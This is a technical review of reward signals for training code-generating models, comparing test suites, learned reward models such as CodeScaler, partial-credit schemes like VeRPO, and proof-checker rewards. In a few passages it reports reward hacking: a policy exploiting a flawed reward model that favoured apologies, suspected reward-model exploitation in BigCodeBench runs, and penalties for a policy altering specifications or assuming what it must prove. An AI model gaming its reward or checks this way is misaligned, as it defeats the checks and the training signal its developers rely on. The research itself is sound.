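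*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about the noise, a model that predicts noisy comparisons well will, with high probability, rank programs in nearly the order of their true rewards.

The argument depends on the errors being scattered across tasks. If 80% of the suites miss the bug, the model learns that starting from zero is fine, and may reward it even on the tasks whose tests catch it. Because learning across tasks favors the majority verdict, it corrects errors found in a few suites but spreads errors found in most of them.

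Researchers have studied a similar problem in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) points out that certain examples get the wrong label every time, rather than at random. Tests have the same problem, since a suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it on every run, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes. Averaging out these errors therefore requires other suites, not more runs of the same one. In synthetic experiments, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared random label errors with errors that the strong model could easily imitate, and found that the structure of the errors mattered a great deal, as well as their number. The paper conjectures that a model that is good at imitating its labels will be worse at improving on them.

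Machine-written test suites share errors, such as usually leaving out negative numbers. Shi and colleagues found such gaps even in tests of simple functions, so the complexity of the code doesn't explain them. The problem can be worse when a model writes the code before the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) describes how faults in the code reappear in the tests, so the code passes them and the faults stay hidden.

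In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. They also found that models' mistakes were much less varied than people's, and that test suites built mainly from model-written data missed more of the bugs that people had written.

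Ma and colleagues also show why adding tests of the same kind stops helping. If the average correlation between the tests' results is $\rho$, then $n$ tests are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 tests are worth about 20, and no number of tests is worth more. If each test catches a bug 10% of the time, the suite's detection rate levels off at about 88%. Similar arithmetic applies to suites for different tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.05, labels from 1,000 tasks average out the errors about as well as labels from 20 unrelated ones. Developers should therefore gain more from varying who or what writes the tests than from adding tasks whose tests all come from the same model.

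### What makes a generative verifier work?

Venkatkrishna and colleagues built the Aletheia testbed to find out which parts of an expensive training recipe matter. They used competition problems with about 25 tests each, and kept only those whose tests correctly classified more than 90% of known correct programs and more than 90% of known wrong ones. The verifier is given between two and five programs written by the same model, exactly one of which passes every test. It reasons in text, then picks one. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

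The full recipe trains the verifier with GRPO and lets it reason for up to 16,384 tokens. Training is *on-policy*, meaning the verifier learns from answers it has just written, both right and wrong. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed these ingredients one at a time. The table gives the share of right picks, averaged over four evaluation sets, for each verifier size in parameters.

| Training recipe | 1.5 billion | 14 billion |
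|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 80.5% |
| Short reasoning only | 35.4% | 54.3% |
| Fixed set of answers instead of its own latest ones | 21.1% | 73.9% |
| Right answers only | 32.3% | about 68% |
| Random guessing | 32.1% | 32.1% |

Long reasoning helped the large verifier most. With both versions limited to 4,096 tokens, the reasoning style accounted for 8.4 points of the 26-point gap, and raising the limit to 16,384 added almost 18 more. For the small verifier, the same two changes added 2.4 and 6.6 points.

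On-policy training mattered most for the small verifier. Without it, only 43% of the verifier's answers contained a readable verdict, which is why it did worse than guessing. At 14 billion parameters, removing on-policy training lowered the score by less than seven points and cut the compute for each training step to about a fifth. Leaving out wrong answers lowered the score by 12 or 13 points at every size. It also made training less stable for larger verifiers, whose rewards stopped rising and sometimes fell.

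The training lists contained only easy comparisons, where each wrong program failed at least half the tests. With the full recipe, the 14B verifier picked correctly 88.0% of the time on new lists of this kind. It was 83.7% accurate both on programs from stronger models and on programs with edits designed to mislead it. But its accuracy fell to 66.8% when the wrong programs passed between 70% and 90% of the tests. On those lists, training on the fixed set of answers worked just as well (67.6%), and only long reasoning made a large difference.

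In a more practical trial, the verifiers chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and running the benchmark's tests to find a passing program solved 26.2%. Choosing with the verifiers solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best verifier achieved almost nine-tenths of the possible gain over random choice without running any programs.

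These results measure agreement with tests, so a verifier that spotted a bug the tests had missed would be scored as wrong. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also did not train a policy with their verifiers, because of the expense. They measured how well the verifiers ranked programs instead, since a policy learns from comparisons throughout the group and not just from the top-ranked program. When the wrong programs were nearly correct, the fully trained 14B verifier ordered only about two-thirds of pairs correctly, which is a weak signal for a policy whose remaining mistakes are small.

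### Predicting test results, and doing without them

Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained a model to judge tests instead of programs. It reads a source file, its existing tests and one new test, then predicts whether the tests will compile and run, and whether the new test will exercise more lines of code and catch more mutants. The labels came from running 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go. The best version had an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the same 7B model before training.

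It did less well on newer projects with tests written by six other models. Its score for predicting whether the tests would run fell from 0.69 to between 0.55 and 0.57, depending on the language. Errors cancel out in some of its totals. It predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests would be useful, close to the true 36%, but it predicted 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. Bruches and colleagues have not used the model in reinforcement learning, though it could one day help choose tests for a suite.

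CodeRM-NT (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) is a reward model for Python programs that is trained without tests. Its labels come from a language model acting as a judge. The judge guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible solutions and spends more effort on the promising ones. The reward model learns to predict the resulting ratings.

Xia and colleagues then trained five policies with this reward model and compared them with policies trained on machine-written tests. The average of six benchmark scores was higher with CodeRM-NT in all five cases, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Of the 30 individual scores, 19 were higher with CodeRM-NT, three were tied and eight were lower. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the score on LiveCodeBench rose from 50.3 to 52.1, but the score on a set of hard practical tasks fell from 25.7 to 22.3.

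So a judge's judgments can be at least as useful as machine-written tests, which are often poor. The comparison doesn't include tests built from trusted reference solutions. The reward model still inherits errors, but from the judge instead of the tests. If the judge overlooks negative numbers as often as the models that write tests do, averaging across tasks won't remove that error either.

### Why accuracy falls as the policy changes

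Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of programs, but the policy's programs change throughout training. Suppose a reward model correctly classifies 90% of programs written in a familiar style and 60% of those in an unfamiliar one. If the policy starts by writing 90% of its programs in the familiar style, the reward model's accuracy is 87%. If training reduces that share to 40%, accuracy falls to 72%, even though the unchanged reward model still scores 87% on the original set.

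The wrong programs also become harder to spot. A policy soon stops writing programs like program 5, which fail on almost every list, so a growing share of its errors are subtle. Aletheia's drop from 88.0% to 66.8% on nearly correct programs indicates how much this could matter.

Training also pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model for general text that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned the pattern and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

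One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the original examples, weighting each by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial one. In the example above, unfamiliar programs have gone from 10% of the policy's output to 60%, so on average each would count six times as much. Retraining at intervals clearly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But weighting can't supply examples of programs that the initial policy never wrote. For those, the developer needs new rollouts and new labels, which usually means running tests again.

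## Which reward has trained the better policy when both were tried?

Only a few research teams have trained the same policy with both rewards, and the results have differed by year. A reward model produced the better policy in 2024, while tests mostly did in 2025. In 2026, a new reward model beat tests in every comparison its developers ran, but it had learned from an unusually good set of tests.

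### Mixed results up to early 2026

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhu from the developer of CodeScaler) reports an early comparison. The researchers had about 40,000 coding and mathematics problems. Each coding problem came with tests, but some had only a few, so the researchers expected raw pass-or-fail results to be a noisy reward. They trained a reward model on those results, expecting it to be more robust and generalize better. They report that training with the reward model clearly did better than training with the raw results on two sets of problems, Leetcode and Leetcode-zh. Both sets were in-house, so nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat the measurement.

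A year later, Zeng and colleagues got a less favorable result with the reward model they had built from machine-written tests. They trained each of three policies twice, once with the 7B reward model and once with an all-or-nothing test reward. They used Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, needs no extra network to estimate the expected reward, and trained on the quarter of their problems that had low pass rates and varied results. The table shows average scores across nine benchmarks.

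| Starting policy | Before training | Trained with the reward model | Trained with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Two of the three gaps are only 0.6 points, which is very little for single runs. The clear difference is in the middle row. There, training with the reward model almost matched training with tests on HumanEval (83.5 against 84.1). But on the main set of BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calling software libraries, training with the reward model lowered the score from 45.8 to 41.9, while training with tests raised it to 48.6. Zeng and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

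The same reward model was much more useful for best-of-N selection than for training. Using it to choose among 64 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct gave an average score of 57.8, which is 2.6 points higher than the policy's single default answer. Training that policy with it gained 0.1 points. One likely reason is that selection, unlike training, doesn't change the programs that the reward model scores.

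By 2025 DeepSeek had also changed its mind, and it avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its reasons were that the policy could exploit a reward model and that retraining one takes extra resources. It based these on experience, not on a matched trial. The length of the runs may explain part of the change, because a reward model that is accurate enough for a short run can still fail in a long one. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, whereas Zeng and colleagues trained their base model for 80.

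*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried Zeng and colleagues' reward model again, with Qwen3-8B and 7,436 competition problems. The paper mainly studied a third reward, VeRPO, which gives partial credit for tests passed. When the policy wrote one program per problem, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing test reward by 1.26 points on average and the reward model by 2.18, so the all-or-nothing test reward was 0.92 points ahead of the reward model. When the policy could revise its program up to three times after seeing the test results, training with the reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while training with tests stayed stable.

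A reward model's win over tests means little if the tests are poor. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models on hard problems from Zeng and colleagues' collection. They compared the test reward with several rewards that never run the code, none of them a learned reward model. One was static checking, in which a program analyzes the code's text for faults. Tests gave Qwen2.5-Coder its best score on three of five benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues judge static checking the better reward for the other three models, although for one of them, Seed-Coder, the average difference is only about 0.1 points. If static checking can match a test suite, beating that suite is weak evidence that a reward model is good.

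### CodeScaler

Zhu and colleagues built CodeScaler to fix what they saw as the two weaknesses of earlier reward models: unreliable labels and unstable training. They made it in four steps:

1. **Train a policy with tests.** Qwen3-8B-Base trained with GRPO for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems. DeepCoder keeps a problem only if it has at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all.
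2. **Turn the rollouts into pairs.** Zhu and colleagues discarded the first 100 steps. From the rest they paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs.
3. **Add mismatched code.** They extended about 30% of the data with programs written for a different problem, labeled as wrong. This teaches the reward model to compare the code with the task.
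4. **Train the scorer.** They started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, and trained it on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Rollouts from steps 100 to 250 include the subtler mistakes that a policy makes as it improves. The pairing rule also helps, because it pairs Program 6 from the largest-number example, which Zeng and colleagues' rule leaves out, with each program that passes all three tests.

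CodeScaler's reward also needs a floor. A Bradley-Terry score $z$ can be negative, so a reward of zero for broken code could be higher than the reward for working code. Zhu and colleagues therefore transform the score:

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln(1+e^{z}) & \text{if the code parses} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A raw score of 5 becomes 5.01 and a raw score of −2 becomes 0.13, so code that parses always earns more than code that doesn't. The answer must also contain exactly one block of code. Early in training, the share of invalid answers rose to between 30% and 37%. By step 250 it had fallen to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy.

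Zhu and colleagues then trained new policies for 250 steps on three collections of problems, using either CodeScaler or the collection's own tests to provide the reward. KodCode and rStarCoder, unlike DeepCoder, consist of machine-written problems with machine-written tests. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Practice problems | Policy | Before training | Trained with tests | Trained with CodeScaler |
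|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 8B | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 |
| KodCode | 14B | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

Training with CodeScaler gave better results than training with tests in all six rows and on 21 of the 24 benchmark scores behind them. (The paper reports a gain of 3.27 points for the 8B policy on CodeForces after training on DeepCoder, but the scores, 16.43 and 19.61, differ by 3.18.) The largest gain was 4.23 points, for the 14B policy trained on DeepCoder. A good part of it came from MBPP, where the policy scored 75.45 after training with tests and 81.61 after training with CodeScaler. But the policy also reached 81.22 with Zeng and colleagues' reward model, so that part of the gain is not specific to CodeScaler.

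The older reward models did worse than tests overall. On DeepCoder, the 8B policy averaged 33.19 with Zeng and colleagues' model and 29.33 with the Skywork model, against 37.01 with tests. The 14B policy averaged 38.17 and 35.08 with the same two models, against 39.12 with tests. Training with either reward model still raised both policies well above their untrained scores.

Since CodeScaler is a retrained Skywork model, Zhu and colleagues could measure what each change contributed. Adding the syntax check and the score transformation to the original Skywork model raised the 8B policy's average from 29.33 to 32.00. Replacing that model with CodeScaler raised it to 38.56, so most of the improvement came from the new training pairs. Smaller versions of CodeScaler produced lower averages. The version with 4 billion parameters gave 37.20, about the same as with tests, and the one with 1.7 billion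 gave 35.40, which is below the result with tests.

### What the CodeScaler result depends on

Zhu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. Some of the gaps are small, such as the 8B policy's gain of 1.94 points on CodeContests, which is fewer than five of the 239 problems. Six wins out of six are hard to attribute to luck, but the six runs are not independent, because they all use the same reward model and start from one of two policies.

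In the most informative experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model in the same way, but took the rollouts and the test results used as labels from KodCode. They then used each reward model to train the 8B policy on rStarCoder. The table also includes the policy from the main results that trained on rStarCoder's own tests.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces | Average |
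|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on DeepCoder results | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 | 23.73 |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 | 21.98 |
| Reward model trained on KodCode results | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 | 21.19 |

The reward model did slightly worse than plain tests when its labels came from machine-written tests, but better when they came from verified tests. The advantage therefore seems to come from DeepCoder's verified tests, and CodeScaler applies what it learned from them to problems that lack good tests. Building CodeScaler still required some well-tested problems.

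The results of a second experiment on labels are less clear. Zhu and colleagues relaxed the rule so that a program counted as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests. The 8B policy's average after training on DeepCoder fell from 38.56 to 37.94, which they attribute to noisier labels. But only the MBPP score fell, from 75.90 to 71.09. Scores on the two sets of competition problems, CodeContests and CodeForces, rose by 1.10 and 1.83 points.

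The comparison on DeepCoder also favors CodeScaler in two ways. First, before the new policy began training, CodeScaler had already learned from the results of another 250-step run with tests, as well as from the general preference data behind the Skywork model. A comparison with a policy trained for longer with tests would be fairer. Zhu and colleagues did extend the 8B run with CodeScaler to 650 steps, and its accuracy kept rising, but they report no matching extension with tests. Second, CodeScaler had learned from programs for the same problems on which the new policies then trained.

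The KodCode and rStarCoder rows avoid that overlap and show gains of 0.64 to 2.18 points, but their tests are weaker. To make rStarCoder's tests, a language model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the pipeline keeps the outputs that most of them agree on. Inputs that are too hard for most of the solutions therefore tend to drop out. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the number of ways to plant a flowerbed with $2n-2$ spaces, where $n$ can be anything from 3 to 30. The tests stop at $n = 9$. A naive program that explores two branches at every space passes because it has to follow only about 33,000 paths for $n = 9$, though it would have to follow about 10¹⁷ for $n = 30$.

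The choice of problems mattered about as much as the choice of reward. The 8B policy did better when trained with tests on DeepCoder (37.01) than with CodeScaler on either of the machine-written collections (35.26 and 36.07). The 14B policy did better with CodeScaler on both of those collections (39.44 and 40.60) than with tests on DeepCoder (39.12).

Reward models are attractive mainly because they can score programs for problems that have no tests. To try this, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to DeepCoder's 24,000 and trained the 8B policy on the mixture. The policy averaged 39.60 when trained with CodeScaler, 32.43 with Zeng and colleagues' model and 30.98 with the Skywork model. Training with the Skywork model collapsed, as answers became extremely long and scores fell sharply, and its figure is from the best point before that. With Zeng and colleagues'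 model, the policy got steadily worse during training.

Zhu and colleagues describe the CodeScaler result as a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained policy. The policy had already reached 38.56 with DeepCoder alone, so the extra 20,000 problems added only about one point of that gain. The new problems had no tests, so no policy in this experiment was trained with tests. The nearest comparison is the 37.01 that the 8B policy reached with tests on DeepCoder. Extra problems may be able to add more than one point, because if the run kept the usual settings of 250 steps with 128 problems each, the policy trained on at most 32,000 of the 44,000 problems.

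### Does a graded score teach more than pass or fail?

Zhu and colleagues think CodeScaler beats tests because its score is graded. When a policy solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains no success with probability

$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-p)^G$$

If a policy succeeds on 2% of rollouts, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail is 0.98⁸, or 85%. With an all-or-nothing reward, the policy learns nothing from those groups. Doubling the group to 16 rollouts still leaves 72% of groups without a success, and a group needs 35 rollouts before a success is more likely than not. A reward model gives the eight failing programs different scores, so every group produces an update.

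That update helps only if the program with the higher score really is closer to being correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes small differences count as much as large ones. Suppose all eight programs are wrong, and the reward model gives one of them 3.9 and the other seven 3.8. The first program's advantage is 2.65, the same as a test-based reward would give the only correct program in a group of eight. A small difference in score between wrong programs can therefore change the policy as much as a correct solution would.

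The evidence suggests that a graded score is not enough to outperform tests. The Skywork model and Zeng and colleagues' model both give graded scores, and both did worse than tests. So did the version of CodeScaler trained on KodCode's labels, which differs from the successful version only in its training data. Grading may still help once the scores are accurate. The 14B policy gained more than four points on CodeForces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, after training on DeepCoder or rStarCoder, and groups without a success are most common on hard problems. But test suites also miss the most bugs on hard problems, so the same gain could come from more accurate verdicts. Reducing CodeScaler's scores to pass or fail and training again would test this directly, but Zhu and colleagues report no such run.

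Researchers have studied graded rewards more thoroughly with partial credit from tests, which involves no reward model. Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from rewarding the fraction of tests passed, though they confirmed that this reward was more finely graded. Among groups whose programs did not all get the same reward, 77.5% contained at least three different values. In their main run, with a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, partial credit sped up early learning. By the end, the two rewards gave nearly equal results on first attempts (40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without), and all-or-nothing training was ahead when the model had 16 attempts (57.6% against 55.6%). The two policies had learned to solve nearly the same practice tasks, differing on 97 of 3,521.

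To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks for which a group of rollouts contained no fully correct program. For each task, they had a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 that the policy never saw. They applied one small update based on the group's partial credit and measured the change in the policy's probability of writing that solution. On average, the probability barely changed. When they added a correct program to the group, the same kind of update made the solution noticeably more likely.

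Programs in the same group pushed training in different directions. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the wrong programs into those that needed a small fix and those with an unpromising approach, such as a method too slow to finish. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of these, the best-scoring unpromising program passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 225 of the 392 tasks, at least one unpromising program got a positive advantage while a fixable one got a negative advantage. One task was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. A program much closer to the right method scored lower because of a logical slip.

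Simple fixes did not help. When Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, the model solved 40.4% of problems on the first attempt. They also tried partial credit for the first third of training and pass-or-fail rewards for the rest. That model solved 40.6%, the same as with pass-or-fail rewards throughout.

### Partial credit that does help

VeRPO, the third reward in Wang and colleagues' comparison, starts from a more specific diagnosis. Most of the tests in a suite are easy. Before training, Qwen3-8B's programs passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times in five for 53% of the problems in TACO. A program can therefore earn nearly all of the partial credit by handling easy inputs. VeRPO weights test $j$ by

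$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{N_j}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test and $N_j$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. The top of the fraction gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. The bottom stops a crowd of similar tests from outvoting a few unusual ones.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and 10 hard ones, each passed by 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, A scores higher, 0.82 to 0.50. A still scores higher when tests are weighted by difficulty alone, 13.5 to 10.85, because there are so many easy tests. With VeRPO's weights, B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135.

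VeRPO adds a second reward for passing the whole suite, and this reward shrinks slightly with every extra attempt. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately in the setting where the policy can revise its program.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, with standard GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Tests weighted by difficulty only | 30.28 | 35.23 |
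| VeRPO's test weights only | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's whole-suite reward only | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Both parts of VeRPO | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed did worse than rewarding pass or fail on both benchmarks, as Li and colleagues also found. The full VeRPO method gained 8.83 points over standard GRPO on the Codeforces problems, and partial credit accounts for 5.76 of them. The other 3.07 come from VeRPO's whole-suite reward, which gives no credit for a partly correct program but, unlike standard GRPO, discounts late successes and does not divide by the standard deviation. Across all the benchmarks, VeRPO's average gain over the pass-or-fail reward was 3.12 points when the policy could revise its program.

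VeRPO also reduced the share of groups that produced no gradient, from between 60% and 70% with the all-or-nothing reward to below 25% for most of training. Rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed also reduced this share substantially, but it made the policy worse, so VeRPO's benefit came from how it weighted the tests.

### Partial credit from a proof checker

A graded reward can also come from a mathematical proof. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Ma and colleagues who submitted programs to LeetCode) trained policies to write programs together with proofs that they are correct. Each task comes with a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee. A proof checker splits the specification into separate claims, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one for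 every possible input, whereas exhaustive testing can cover inputs only up to a size limit.

On the largest-number task, program 3 would always meet the condition that no number in the list exceeds the result. But when every number is negative, it would break the condition that the result is in the list. The proof checker would therefore reject it even if no one had thought to test negative numbers.

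An ordinary proof checker's verdict is also all-or-nothing. Ma and colleagues instead use its report of which obligations failed. They sort the obligations into categories, such as conditions on the result and checks that the program never reads outside an array. If category $c$ has $N_c$ obligations and $e_c$ of them fail, the partial score is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,(N_c-e_c)/N_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

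where $w_c$ is the category's weight and a category's share can't fall below zero. Conditions on the result have a weight of 1 and array checks a weight of 0.5. Suppose the largest-number task has two obligations of each kind, and program 3 fails only one condition on the result. Its score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or 0.67. A program that meets every obligation scores 1 and gets a bonus of 2, for a total of 3. Ma and colleagues fix the list of obligations in advance, so the policy can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones. They also subtract points if the policy alters the specification or tells the checker to assume something it was supposed to prove.

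They trained a 35B model on DafnyBench, a collection of programs in Dafny, a language with its own proof checker. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward of 1 for a complete and honest proof and 0 for anything else, using the same number of steps and other settings. The table shows the share of unseen tasks on which the model produced a fully proved program.

| Task | Before training | Pass or fail | Partial credit |
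|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program and its proof | 66.1% | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| Write only the missing parts of the proof | 67.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |

Partial credit added 22.5 points on the first task and only 1.5 on the second. Ma and colleagues attribute the large gain to groups in which every attempt fails, because only partial credit gives the policy something to learn from in those groups. That is probably part of the reason, but the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks, so its average success rate doesn't explain why the gains differ so much. On the first task, the policy also had help from a second model trained to write proofs, and each run's helper was trained with the same kind of reward as its policy. The helper was not the main cause of the gain, since a policy trained with partial credit and no helper still reached 88.7%. The scores of all the trained policies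 are somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same unseen tasks.

The size of the bonus may explain why partial credit worked better here than in Li and colleagues' experiments. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes 99 of 100 tests earns 0.99, barely less than the 1 a correct program earns. Here a partial proof earns at most 1 and a complete one at least 2. Each proved obligation also covers every input, so a program can't earn credit by handling only the easy cases. But proving that a program gives the right answer doesn't limit its running time, so a correct but very slow program can earn the full reward. Each task also needs a formal specification, which ordinary programming problems don't have.

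## What does each reward cost?

A reward has a one-off cost before training starts and a further cost for every rollout. For a test-based reward, the developer pays first to obtain tests and reference solutions, then to run each program. For a reward model, the developer pays first to label programs and train the scorer, then to run the network once on each program.

### One-off costs

Tests cost little when a competition site or software project has already published them, but making and checking new ones can be expensive. To build 200,000 verified training samples, *X-Coder* (2026) used models to write 1.6 million long candidate solutions and ran code about 24 million times. If each run took 0.05 seconds, 256 processor cores would finish them in about 80 minutes, so most of the expense was probably in writing the solutions.

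Training a reward model on test results takes compute beyond that needed to run the tests. After labeling their programs, Zeng and colleagues used 192 GPU-hours to train the reward model, whereas training a policy with reinforcement learning took 48, on newer GPUs. If tests took up half the time of each policy run and the reward model's scores took no time, the reward model would save 24 GPU-hours per run. It would take eight runs to make up for the 192 GPU-hours of training.

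CodeScaler took more compute to set up, because its labels came from a full training run with tests. That run already produces a trained policy, so building a reward model this way makes more sense for training many policies, or for scoring programs for problems that have no tests, than for training a single policy.

### Running the tests

Suppose one training step produces 4,096 rollouts, each with 100 tests that take 0.05 seconds apiece. Running all the tests takes 4,096 × 100 × 0.05 = 20,480 core-seconds, or 80 seconds on 256 cores.

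An all-or-nothing reward doesn't need all of those runs, because one failed test settles the verdict. If a wrong program fails each test with probability $q$, independently of the others, the average number of tests it runs before stopping is

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}$$

where $n$ is the size of the suite. With 100 tests, a program that fails half of them stops after two on average, and one that fails a tenth of them stops after ten. Correct programs still run the whole suite, so the saving shrinks as the policy improves.

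| Share of rollouts that are correct | Run every test | Stop at first failure (wrong programs fail half the tests) | Stop at first failure (wrong programs fail a tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 s | 9 s | 15 s |
| 50% | 80 s | 41 s | 44 s |
| 90% | 80 s | 72 s | 73 s |

Partial credit rules out this shortcut. A reward based on the fraction of tests passed needs every result, and so does VeRPO.

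Slow programs can use far more CPU time than the rest of the batch. Suppose 5% of the 4,096 rollouts never finish and the time limit is 10 seconds per test. Running them on all 100 tests would take 204,800 core-seconds, adding 800 seconds to the step on 256 cores. If testing stopped at the first timeout, they would add only 8 seconds.

Measured compute times are longer than in this example. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran full test suites on programs written for competition problems. With 64 parallel workers, testing 1,024 programs took 552.4 seconds on average, or about 35 worker-seconds per program, compared with five core-seconds in the example. Checking 1,024 answers to mathematics problems took 3.9 seconds, so they trained on mathematics and code in separate stages.

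*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 427.2 seconds for 2,048 programs on 384 cores, or 80 core-seconds per program. At that rate, the 4,096 rollouts in the example would take 21 minutes on 256 cores.

### One pass through a reward model

A reward model reads the task and the program once, so its scoring time depends on their length and not on how many tests the task has. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model. It scored 133 programs a second on MBPP, where programs averaged 145 tokens, and 23 a second on the competition problems in CodeContests, where they averaged 897. The CodeContests programs were about six times as long and took about six times as long to score.

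Zhu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler took 146.1 seconds to score eight programs for each of 467 problems on one A100 GPU, or 0.039 seconds per program. At that rate, the 4,096 rollouts in the example would take about 160 seconds on one A100, or 40 seconds on four.

At the January 2026 cloud prices that Orlanski and colleagues list, 64 cores cost about as much per hour as one 48 GB GPU, so the 256 cores in the example cost about as much as four of those GPUs, though an A100 is more powerful. For similar money, the reward model takes 40 seconds, running every test takes 80, and stopping at the first failure takes between 9 and 73. On these assumptions, tests are cheaper early in training, when most programs fail quickly, and the reward model is cheaper later. With the heavier test suites in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the reward model would be cheaper throughout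 training.

### How much accuracy does the extra speed cost?

Orlanski and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of speed and accuracy, though they studied best-of-N selection and did not train a policy. They asked which methods lie on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other method is both faster and more accurate.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 128 programs for each problem. Orlanski and colleagues trained reward models of 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters with the Bradley-Terry loss, on up to six pairs of correct and incorrect programs per problem. They repeated training with six random seeds. The reward models ran on one GPU and the test suites ran on 64 CPU cores, which cost roughly the same per hour.

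Accuracy here is the chance that the top-ranked program in a random set of 64 is correct. The simplest baseline is majority voting, which picks the program that appears most often after a tool has standardized the formatting. These are the results on CodeContests:

| Method | Accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no tests | 2.55% | 64,778 |
| 500M reward model | 5.33% | 52.49 |
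| 1.5B reward model | 6.34% | 22.53 |
| One test, then majority voting | 15.72% | 131.73 |
| Ten tests, then majority voting | 17.12% | 120.93 |
| Ten tests, then the 500M reward model | 17.54% | 73.22 |
| Ten tests, then the 1.5B reward model | 18.06% | 65.80 |
| Full test suite | 20.69% | 2.95 |

The 1.5B reward model alone was almost eight times as fast as the full suite but less than a third as accurate. Ten tests with majority voting were nearly three times as accurate as the reward model and more than five times as fast, and even a single test beat it.

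The full suite has the highest accuracy because Orlanski and colleagues define a correct program as one that passes every test. Running every test therefore always finds a correct program if the set contains one, and the 20.69% is the chance that a set of 64 programs does. As in the Aletheia trials, accuracy means agreement with the tests, so the comparison can't show whether any method improves on the full suite.

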